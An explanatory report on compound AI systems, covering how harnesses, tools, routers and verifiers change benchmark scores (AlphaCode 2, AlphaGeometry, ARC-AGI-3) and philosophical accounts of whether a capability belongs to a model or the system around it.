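# Compound AI systems as a unit of capability distinct from the underlying model

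## What a compound AI system is

A compound AI system is software that performs a task by combining one or more AI models with other parts, such as a search tool, a program that runs code, or a checker that tests answers. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web before it replies and a coding assistant that edits files, runs the project's tests and tries again when they fail. Both could contain the same model, and that model might fail at a task in one and succeed in the other. A claim about what "an AI" can do is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether it concerns the model or the whole system.

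### Some vocabulary

In this report, a model is a trained neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, a developer runs the network on huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights then stay fixed, and each later use of the model is called inference.

Language models read and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They generate one token at a time, adding each to the text from which they compute the next. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A file on someone's disk or a conversation from last week has no effect on the output unless it is put in that window, and much of what a compound system does is decide what to put there.

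A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train the model, and inference compute is the number used each time the model runs. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of scientific evidence for decision-makers, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AIs.

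Policy documents already distinguish between models and systems. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system as an application that combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. By this definition, almost any AI the public can use is a system, since even a bare chat page has an interface. The word "compound" shifts attention to the components that help do the task.

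### How the term arose

*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term "compound AI system" to a February 2024 post by Zaharia and colleagues from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. According to this survey, the post argued that better AI performance increasingly came from compound systems and not from large language models (LLMs) working alone. Another survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), restates the definition: a compound AI system tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components, whereas a single model is a statistical model, for example one that predicts the next token. It adds that people use the term more or less interchangeably with "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs".

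The practice was older than the name, and two systems from the preceding three months show what it looked like.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes how AlphaCode 2 competes in programming contests, where entrants write short programs to solve hard puzzles. A family of models, all fine-tuned (trained further) from Google's Gemini Pro, generates up to a million candidate programs for each problem. The system runs each candidate on the problem's example test and discards those that don't compile or give the wrong answer. This removes about 95% of the candidates, leaving about 50,000. A separate model generates new test inputs, and the system groups programs that behave alike on them and keeps the ten largest groups. Another fine-tuned model scores how likely each candidate is to be correct, and the system submits the best one from each group, for at most ten submissions.

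On 77 problems from 12 contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, which Google DeepMind estimates would beat 85% of entrants. The first AlphaCode had solved 25%. Part of the improvement came from a much better underlying model, since the first AlphaCode also sampled, filtered and clustered. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what its predecessor achieved with a million. But even with the same weights, AlphaCode 2's solve rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples it drew.

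*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a compound system that proves theorems in plane geometry. The system pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra. The engine first deduces everything it can from the premises. If the theorem is not among the results, the language model proposes one extra construction, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again with the enlarged diagram. The loop ends when the engine reaches the theorem or the system hits a maximum number of rounds.

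Trinh and colleagues tested several versions on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Solver | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing full proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with construction rules written by humans | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (engine with its own language model) | 25 |

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general model, added one problem to the 14 the engine solved alone. The language model that Trinh and colleagues trained from scratch on 100 million machine-generated proofs added 11. The engine alone therefore accounted for more than half of the final score of 25, but the choice of model decided whether the combination was worth building. GPT-4's score of zero does not measure how AlphaGeometry's own language model performs without the engine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving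 Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) claims the level in its title for AlphaGeometry's successor.

Contest results are one reason to build this way, and *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) gives others from everyday engineering. A model's knowledge is limited to its training data, and a model cannot reliably do exact calculation, act on outside systems or check its own output. The paper argues that making the model larger does not remove these limits. A single model also uses the same resources on every request, however easy. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, a small model running on a local machine solved 78%, while the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times more per question. A compound system can send the easy questions to the small model and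 use the expensive models only for the others.

In the three case studies by Gravara and colleagues, the compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single model's accuracy, with up to 60% less delay and up to 71% lower cost. They gave up a little accuracy to save time and money, a different trade-off from AlphaGeometry's. Whether combining components adds ability depends a good deal on the task and the components.

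According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements in AI came largely from bigger models, more data and more initial training, but improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### A notation for systems

Chen and colleagues write the general form as

Compound AI System = f(L, C, D)

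L is the set of one or more language models in the system. C is the set of other components, each with its own function, output and parameters, such as search tools, code runners, and encoders that turn images into something a language model can process. Chen and colleagues also include prompting techniques in C, even though a prompt is only text. D is the design, which specifies which parts connect, in what order, and what coordinates them. Chen and colleagues don't count training or fine-tuning a model without adding other components as building a compound system, because it changes the model itself, though not everyone would draw the line there.

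The formula is shorthand for stating exactly what changed between two experiments, and can't be used to calculate a result. In AlphaGeometry, L is one language model, C is the symbolic engine, and D is the rule that the two take turns until they find a proof or run out of rounds. Replacing the specially trained model with GPT-4 changes L but keeps the same engine. In AlphaCode 2, drawing a million samples instead of a hundred changes D without changing L.

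Lee and colleagues use a more detailed notation, in which a system Φ is a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a call to a model or a search, and each arrow carries the output of one node to the next. An arrow can be conditional, so that it is active only when the system is in a certain state, and the path through the graph then varies from one request to another. They also write down what it means for such a system to do well. Given N test questions q₁ to q_N, each with reference information m (usually the right answer), and a scoring rule μ, the system's performance is

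(1/N) × Σ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

or, in words, the average score of its final answers. Only Φ appears inside the scoring rule. The average belongs to the whole system, and nothing in it says how much of the credit should go to L.

### One coding task, step by step

An invented but typical example shows how the work is divided. An online shop's software crashes when a customer opens an empty basket, so a programmer types "fix the empty-basket crash" into a coding assistant. The project has 2,000 files, far too many to fit in the model's context window. It also has a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code works correctly.

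The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores any memory, checks the output and determines when to stop.

1. **Retrieve files.** A search component, the retriever, looks through the project for code related to baskets and returns five files. The retriever decides which five. If the faulty file is not among them, the model has to guess at code it has never received.

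2. **Build the prompt.** The harness joins the standing instructions, the programmer's request and the five files into one text. It decides the order, and what to cut if the text is too long.

3. **Call the model.** The model takes in that text and returns a proposed edit. The content of the edit is the model's decision.

4. **Run the tests.** The harness applies the edit to a copy of the project and hands it to a tool that executes the test suite. Here the suite is the verifier, the component that judges whether a candidate answer is correct. It decides pass or fail, and it can only catch the faults its tests look for. Suppose that one test fails, with a message about division by zero.

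5. **Feed the error back.** The harness adds the failed edit and the error message to the prompt. It decides how much of the test log to include.

6. **Retry.** The harness calls the model again. The weights are exactly as before, but the input now contains a precise description of what went wrong, and the model returns a different edit. This time every test passes.

7. **Stop.** A rule in the harness ends the loop when the tests pass or after five attempts, whichever comes first. The programmer receives the second edit and never sees the first.

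The system gave the programmer a working fix, but an examiner who scored only the model's first reply would have concluded that the model cannot fix the bug.

The shop example contains all three kinds of building block that Gravara and colleagues describe: a model, tools such as the test runner, and algorithms, which are fixed rules that pass work around and enforce limits. Control logic is their term for the decisions about which component processes what, and with which context. In this example, ordinary code makes nearly all of these decisions. Many coding assistants leave more of them to the model, which can then request a particular file or a test run, or mark the job as finished. An agent is a system in which a model acts in repeated steps like this, using tools and receiving their results. The harness in an agent still carries out each request, determines which tools are available,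 and ends the run at its limit.

### An earlier version of the idea

Five years before the Berkeley post, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that advanced AI should be pictured as many services, such as translation, design or the development of further AI. Much of the literature had instead imagined a single superintelligent agent with goals of its own. In Drexler's account, specialised providers would combine to deliver complex services, and some of them would only coordinate the others. Agents would be one kind of product among many. He called this "Comprehensive AI Services", or CAIS, an abbreviation that Chen and colleagues also use for compound AI systems.

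Part of Drexler's forecast was wrong. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models turned out to provide translation, summaries, conversation and code from a single general technology. He thought the broader picture had held up, since developers were by then connecting those models into chains of tools. If one model can do work that once needed several separate parts, though, future models may also do some of what compound systems add today.

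Whether the system is a unit of capability in its own right depends on three narrower questions. The measurement question is whether anyone can work out how much of a system's test result came from the model and how much from everything around it. The forecasting question is whether trends in training compute predict what systems will be able to do. They may not, because a programmer can rewrite a harness in an afternoon, while a new model takes a training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The governance question is whether rules and safety tests that cover only the model can deal with an ability that appears only after somebody else has connected the model to tools.

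## Where the model ends and the system begins

How much of a result came from the model depends on what counts as the model. In everyday use, the word covers at least four things, ranging from a file on a disk to a subscription product.

The narrowest definition of a model is its weights together with its architecture, the fixed arrangement of mathematical operations that specifies where each weight is used. People can copy, sell or steal this file, but it can't answer a question unless software runs it.

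A wider boundary includes the code that runs the network and samples from it. For each new token, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling code picks one. Someone has to choose how often the code picks an unlikely token and how many answers it draws, and these choices affect scores. AlphaCode 2, for example, scored higher when it drew more samples.

A still wider sense of "model" includes everything behind the provider's application programming interface (API). Most people who build on a commercial model never have access to its weights. Their software sends text to the API and gets text back. In between, the provider may add instructions, block some requests, summarise a long conversation or choose which of several networks will reply. Customers call all of this the model because they see one name and one price.

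The widest boundary is the finished product, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant, with its buttons, stored files, memory and tools.

### A definition from 2026

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a neural network model as its trained parameters (the weights) and architecture. A system is the model plus additional components, including an interface for processing inputs and outputs. By this definition, further training changes the model, while a new prompt or search tool changes only the system. Sampling code also seems to belong to the system, which would mean that every test of a model has included at least a small system around it.

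A review that covered more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, counting a few twice. Definitions of a model often describe it only as part of a system. Others define one particular kind, such as the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI model, without defining a model in general.

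Sun and colleagues trace much of the trouble to an older meaning of "model". In classical AI, as Russell and Norvig's standard textbook presents it, an agent may contain a model of the world that predicts the results of the agent's actions, and another part of the agent then decides what to do. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 still defines a model as a representation of "a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data". Today's language models don't fit this older meaning well, because developers rely on them to make the decisions, and because it is hard to say what they represent once further training has moved them away from simply predicting text.

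The OECD, whose wording most regulators and standards bodies borrowed, switched from one meaning of "model" to another. In 2022 it described models as "actionable representations" of a system's environment, and in 2024 as core components of a system, used to make inferences from inputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the revisions made the ambiguity worse.

The line between model and system has already come up in legal disputes. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images, and privacy regulators objected. The company answered that its recognition algorithm was neutral because it was separate from the database of embeddings (lists of numbers that describe faces). Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes across countries mainly to privacy law. Defining the model by its weights would support Clearview's technical point, since the database is not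 part of the network, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for the two together. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It held them, not the underlying model, at fault because components they had added elicited the obscene output.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what each action does and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports that humans can solve all the games. The score compares the player's efficiency with a human baseline, so finishing a game in many moves earns less than finishing it in a few.

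The games come in separate sets, and much of the confusion in the dispute came from mixing them up. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, describes a public set for demonstration, a semi-private set for testing commercial models through their APIs, and a fully private set for a competition. The public games lack some of the private games' mechanics so that developers can't tune their systems to the test. A score on one set therefore can't substitute for a score on another.

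OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public set with the two settings enabled. The official harness gave 13.3% on the same games, so the settings nearly tripled the score while using about a sixth of the output tokens. The model's official score in July 2026 was 7.8%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it came from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its verified scores.

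The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's claimed 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the record at the time. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified score, so the two results come from different models, harnesses and games.

The two settings control how much of its earlier work the model receives. Before each action, GPT-5.6 Sol works through the problem in private reasoning, which is text the user doesn't see. The official harness discarded this text after every action. The next prompt contained the past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also cut the oldest messages (rolling truncation), which removed the results of early experiments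 from the prompt.

With retained reasoning, the model's earlier private reasoning stays in the conversation. A developer using OpenAI's API passes the previous response's identifier, and OpenAI's software restores the associated reasoning. Compaction replaces rolling truncation, so when the conversation grows too long, the software substitutes a summary. Neither setting changes the model's weights. OpenAI found that, with both settings on, Sol spent less time reasoning before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI published only a combined score for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

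OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but in September ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on the semi-private set, with OpenAI's next flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, that lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context management, which for Astra preserved the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacted long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model generates.

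| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The costs fell as effort rose because Astra finished games in fewer actions, which meant fewer calls to the model.

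The adapter raised the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 60 at medium, so no single figure describes the harness's contribution. In the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points, perhaps because the model needed the extra reasoning to rebuild at each move what the harness had discarded. The same change made almost no difference with the adapter, but scores so close to 100% leave little room for improvement. ARC Prize also uses a single run for each score, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% could be chance.

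Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, cites another of ARC Prize's results, in which Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. There should be little private reasoning to retain at that setting, which suggests that much of the benefit came from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation. Only a test with each feature switched on separately could confirm this.

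Constantin also corrects the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which her own outlet had helped spread. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Still, her headline overstates the harness's role, because the two models scored about 55 points apart in the same harness. Sol also reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's July test, even with retained reasoning and compaction, though that test used the public games. Astra's near-perfect score required both a new model and a harness that preserved its work.

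The mismatched comparison is still easy to make. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column that doesn't name the harness. By then models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%, so the benchmark no longer separated the leading models.

### Chollet's rule

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July result with a rule about which harnesses are fair. According to The Decoder, the rule excludes any harness that was made to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge about its format. It allows general-purpose API settings if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every API user. Chollet conceded that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable as long as testers clearly report the settings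 and the cost.

The case for excluding custom harnesses is strong. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had studied the familiar game and put what they learned into the software, so the 97.1% reflects their understanding of that game as well as the model's, and neither carried over to the unfamiliar one.

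Retained reasoning and compaction are permitted. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and offers them to anyone who uses its API. Other harnesses are harder to classify.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents. Strands Agents gave Claude Opus 5 general tools for searching files and running scripts. It also wrote a program that turned the game board into text, logged every move and carried out the actions the model wrote to a file. Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the official 30.16%, but the two scores probably come from different sets of games, because its test covered 25 games, the same as the number of public ones. ARC Prize's official tests also don't let models run code by default.

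The toolkit is general and open to everyone, so it passes Chollet's rule. The program that connected it to the games contains knowledge of the format, so on a strict reading it fails, but so would ARC Prize's own harness. ARC Prize's documentation, *Benchmarking agent*, specifies that a reply must name an available action, and that one kind of action also takes two coordinates between 0 and 63. No model can play without something that encodes these rules. A more workable test is whether the custom part only connects the model to the game or also helps to solve it. A searchable log of every move arguably does some of both.

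Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent with memory, reusable skills and helper agents, and three changes made to it for ARC-AGI-3. One change makes the harness rebuild the full prompt only after a step that could have changed the state of the game. This change contains no hint about any puzzle, but it fails the rule because Karten made it for this benchmark. It would have passed if a provider had shipped the identical change to all its customers a year earlier. The rule depends on why someone wrote the software, which can be hard to establish from outside.

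The rule still works reasonably well for its purpose, which is to separate scores that show general ability from scores that show heavy preparation for one test. But it doesn't show where the model ends. Compaction can be general, fair and open to everyone, and still be software outside the weights. A provider that writes better compaction software than another may raise its scores without changing its network.

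ARC Prize's testing policy also supports using the adapter. ARC Prize aims to put humans and AIs through the same procedure, and human players remember what they were thinking one move ago. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning therefore imposes a handicap that no human player had. Someone who wants to isolate the model can reply that a human's memory is part of the human, while the adapter's memory is part of the provider's software, but this reply assumes the narrow boundary, which is the point in dispute.

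### Routers

Some products use a router, a component that chooses which of several models receives each request, usually to save money. For example, Gravara and colleagues describe systems that kept easy questions on a small model.

A hypothetical product has a small model that solves 60 of 100 test questions and a large one that solves those 60 and 30 more. To limit costs, its router sends 70 questions to the small model and 30 to the large one. If the router chooses at random, the product will solve about 69 questions on average (60% of the 70, plus 90% of the 30). If it sends the large model exactly the 30 questions that only the large model can solve, the product will solve 90. Both cases use the same weights and the same 70/30 split, so the difference of 21 questions comes entirely from how the router assigns them.

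A product that routes requests between two networks contains two models if "model" means a set of weights, or three if the router is also a trained network. It counts as one model if the word means whatever sits behind the interface, and that model's ability can change overnight when the provider adjusts the router to save money. An outside tester might see the scores move without being able to tell whether the provider had changed a network or only the traffic between networks. Names don't help much either. ARC Prize's table gives GPT-6 a single row and a single score, with Astra, Sol and Luna listed together in brackets.

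Routing can also happen inside a single network. In a design called mixture of experts, each layer contains several blocks of weights, and a small part of the network selects which blocks process each token. That part is trained along with the rest of the network, and the model would not work without it. It belongs to the model by Sun and colleagues' definition, even though it does much the same job as the router in the invented product.

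### Models trained inside a harness

OpenAI says it trains its models the same way it deploys them, with their private reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. So when the official harness deleted Sol's reasoning, it withheld useful information from the model and gave it prompts unlike those it had trained on. The 13.3% on the public games reflects both problems.

A tester who removes the harness may not learn what "the model itself" can do, because training may have adjusted the weights to work with notes that only the harness can supply. If so, the model's performance without the harness is a poor guide to its performance with it, and the harness might do little for a different model. The boundary between model and harness is still clear, since the weights and the harness code are in separate files, but it is unclear how much of the system's performance to credit to each.

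A third harness that keeps the reasoning but presents it in an unfamiliar form might separate the two problems. If the score stayed high, the missing information would have been the main problem. If it dropped, familiarity would matter too. Controlled experiments with several models and harnesses are a more general way to find out.

A generic harness can be useful even if it puts some models at a disadvantage. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize reasoned that a simple setup makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. A model that fails when someone rearranges its notes has a real weakness, and a customer who plans to use it in unusual software would want to know about it.

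### Step-by-step reasoning

Around 2022, researchers found that language models did better on arithmetic and logic problems when prompted to work step by step. Chen and colleagues treat prompting techniques as components outside the model, so by their account the improvement belonged to the system. Developers later trained models to produce such reasoning without the instruction, so the improvement then came from the weights and belonged to the model. A user with a maths problem might have seen nearly the same working in both cases.

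The ability moved from the system into the model, though the boundary between them did not change. Any list of what systems add to models therefore needs a date. Compaction could also move into the model if developers found a way for the network itself to keep a useful record of a long task without outside software.

Training a capability into the model doesn't always make it independent of the system. Astra learned to reason at length in training, but an effort setting in each request controls how much it reasons. In the Standard harness, its score ranged from 38.6% to 62.7% depending on that setting. Even someone who wants to score the weights alone therefore has to choose an effort level.

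### Which boundary to use

The best definition of a model is its weights and architecture. This definition makes it clear whether two people have the same model, and it works for all the cases above. Weights and architecture are also the right unit for questions about making or copying models, because training compute goes into producing the weights, and a thief who takes them can build a new harness later.

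Model weights are a poor unit for scores because they can't produce output on their own. A researcher comparing two training methods has to add sampling code and a simple harness, and keep both the same for each model. ARC Prize's Standard harness suits that purpose, as long as readers remember that some models were trained under richer conditions.

A company choosing a provider should test what the interface returns, since that is what it will pay for. For that buyer, Astra's 99.9% for about $19,000 is more informative than 62.7% for about $26,000. The buyer should also record the date of the test, because the provider can change what is behind the interface.

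The finished product is the right unit for assessing complaints, accidents and what the public can do with AI. The AlienChat court looked at the application because its developers had added the parts that drew out the obscene material.

A score makes sense only when the report specifies the system that was tested. Another tester could try to reproduce "GPT-6 Astra, high effort, Provider Adapter harness, semi-private set, 99.9%, $18,817", whereas "GPT-6, 99.95%" omits most of what produced the number.

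## Whether an ability can belong to the system and not to the model

GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in the other. People can accept both scores and still disagree about what Astra is capable of, because "capability" has at least three meanings.

Ability can mean an observed score. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), for example, defines capability as what an AI system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". By that definition, a model's capability is relative to the harness it is tested in, which leaves no further question about whether the ability belongs to the model or the system. This makes capabilities easy to measure, but it counts a lucky guess as much as skill and implies nothing about results on tests that haven't been run.

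A model's ability can also mean the most that anyone could get out of it with the best possible prompts, tools and software. This upper limit matters in safety testing because an attacker may try harder than the tester did. However, testers can observe only the best result so far, and it isn't clear which tools and software should count towards the limit. If a chess engine counts, for example, then any language model that can copy out the engine's moves has the ability to play chess at grandmaster level under this definition.

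Finally, "ability" can mean a disposition, a tendency to succeed under stated conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model may be able to translate Finnish even if nobody asks it to. People who buy, release or regulate AI mostly need this meaning, since they want to know what will happen in cases they haven't tested.

### Harding and Sharadin's account

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their definition of a capability on the idea of a disposition. In the short version, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses this version for machine-learning systems generally. In the full version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained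 as directed at doing X.

Like Sun and colleagues, Harding and Sharadin equate the model with its weights and architecture. They treat everything else about the test, including the prompt and the sampling code, as a background condition.

The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any given answer, but it would be odd to say that it can do mathematics.

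The difference between competence and performance lies in "some set of background conditions." Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that skill in a badly lit room. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so the failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. On this account, a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, which favours something like ARC Prize's Provider Adapter over a single harness for all models.

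The clause about trying rules out answers that are correct by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the reply "57" is correct but isn't evidence of addition. To test for trying, which doesn't require intentions here, the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24, and checks that the output changes. The tester then changes something that doesn't matter, such as the wording, and checks that the output stays the same.

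### The argument for system capabilities

The case for saying that systems have abilities of their own has three premises:

1. The same model succeeds at a task in one system and fails at it in another.
2. The failure is not only the result of a badly done test.
3. The system's success is stable enough to support predictions.

If all three hold, the system has a capability that the model lacks.

The reverse case, in which a model has an ability that the system lacks, is less controversial. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that perfectly blocks some harmful kind of output. The model still has the ability to produce it, but the system made of the model and the filter does not. Anyone who accepts this description already treats the system as something that can have or lack abilities. The dispute is over whether a system can also have abilities that its model lacks.

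### Is it the same task?

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

The strongest objection is that the model has a different task in each system. If one harness finds the faulty file and the other leaves the model to search for it, the model has an easier job in the first. It can then succeed there and fail in the second, just as a student can pass an easy exam and fail a hard one.

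This is true, but the premise concerns the task the user sets, which is the same in both systems. If the harness reduces the model's share of that task, that is a reason not to credit the model with all of it. A more practical problem is that 45.9% and 55.4% count as "failure" and "success" only if someone sets a pass mark between them, and a pass mark chosen after seeing the scores proves little.

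### Does the harness reveal the ability or add it?

The second premise is the most disputed. The elicitation view, as it can be called, is that a harness only reveals what is already in the weights, so the low score was a poor measurement, like the vase expert's mistakes in bad light. This fits some cases well. For example, ARC Prize's harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, but the model had been able to produce that reasoning all along.

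Research on how little it takes to bring out an ability also supports this view. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance on it. Giving the program access to a trained model can greatly shorten it. Programs of a few kilobytes, or a few pages of text, were enough to get strong performance from existing models in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. A few pages can't contain a language's vocabulary and grammar, so nearly all of the ability to translate must have been in the weights. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that if a model needs only a tiny amount of fine-tuning to succeed at a task, it probably had the ability already.

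The program's length is a useful measure, but it can mislead when the program calls external tools. A one-line call to a search engine can draw on a large part of the web. A fair count would have to include the tools as well as the text that calls them.

A harness can also do the reasoning itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested it on four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Each builder received a small sample of questions with answers and could revise its harness before the final test. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 alone, 0.76 across all 57 harnesses, and 0.91 in the best one.

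Every harness enforced a strict answer format. That fits the elicitation view, because a model may know the answer but lose the mark because the scorer can't read its format. But 31 of the 57 harnesses also contained ordinary code that solved some questions by fixed rules. In BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, the questions depend on whether a character saw something change. Code that tracks who saw what performs the inference the benchmark was supposed to measure. The model revealed no hidden ability on the questions that code answered for it.

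Harding and Sharadin's account allows an ability to belong to the system and not to the model. They treat simple scaffolding as a background condition, but say it is appropriate to treat especially complex scaffolding as creating "a new model", which this report calls a system.

### What if the model writes its own harness?

A defender of the elicitation view can answer that if the model could have written the code, perhaps the ability belonged to the model.

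Qian and colleagues also tested this by having GPT-5.4-mini build harnesses for itself. Its average score rose from 0.49 to 0.68, about half the 0.39 gain it got from harnesses built by GPT-5.5. The results varied widely by benchmark. On BigToM, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.98 with its own harnesses, about as high as with any builder's. On MuMA-ToM, which tests reasoning about several people's goals and beliefs about each other, it scored 0.47 with its own harnesses, the same as with none, and 0.86 with GPT-5.5's. The elicitation view is therefore plausible for BigToM, but on MuMA-ToM GPT-5.4-mini needed a harness that it could not build itself, at least in six attempts.

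Even for BigToM, being able to build something that does a task is different from being able to do the task, just as being able to learn Finnish is different from being able to speak it. GPT-5.4-mini also needed a coding environment, sample answers and several rounds of testing to build its harness, and its weights can't run code on their own.

This reply gets weaker as models need less help. If a model starts with only a general tool for running code and writes whatever else it needs during a task, no outsider has contributed anything specific to that task. It then seems reasonable to credit the model with the ability, as long as the claim mentions the tool. More abilities may fall into this category as automated harness design improves.

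### Is it a general ability?

The objection to the third premise is that a harness may work on only one benchmark. The hand-made harness that worked so well on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game did not help on an unfamiliar one. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, 54 of the 57 harnesses first identified which benchmark a question came from and then applied instructions or code written for that benchmark, so there is little reason to expect them to help with a real argument between neighbours.

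Such systems can still be predictable within their limits. Qian and colleagues found that a harness's best score on the small sample closely tracked its score on the full test, with a correlation of 0.96. But both sets of questions came from the same four benchmarks, so this is evidence only that scores carry over to similar questions. Harnesses that relied on fixed rules were the least consistent from one build to the next, because one mistake in a rule could affect hundreds of questions.

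The best reply is to limit the claim to what the evidence covers. Harding and Sharadin describe a man who has memorised which vases are forgeries. He can't detect forgeries in general, but he could identify them for an auctioneer who only sells vases he has seen before. Likewise, a BigToM harness gives a system the ability to answer the kind of question found in BigToM. That ability is real, but too narrow to be called "understanding other minds". The same caution applies to models, which can memorise benchmarks during training.

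### Four cases

#### A weak model with a calculator

Suppose a small model can read the question "A factory packs 48,317 boxes with 2,296 screws each. How many screws does it need?" but usually gets the multiplication wrong. A calculator can multiply but can't read the question. Together they reliably produce the correct answer, 110,935,832.

The elicitation view explains half of this. The model could already choose the right calculation, but no prompt will make it multiply reliably, because by assumption its weights can't. Only the model and the tool together can answer the question. Even a trivial example like this is enough to show that such abilities exist. In several established methods, the model translates a problem into code and an ordinary program does the exact computation.

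#### A random generator with a perfect verifier

Suppose UNIFORM has unlimited tries and a verifier that never makes a mistake. If each try has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The system will therefore eventually solve any problem whose answer the verifier can recognise. The generator had no ability to elicit, so the system's ability can't have come from it.

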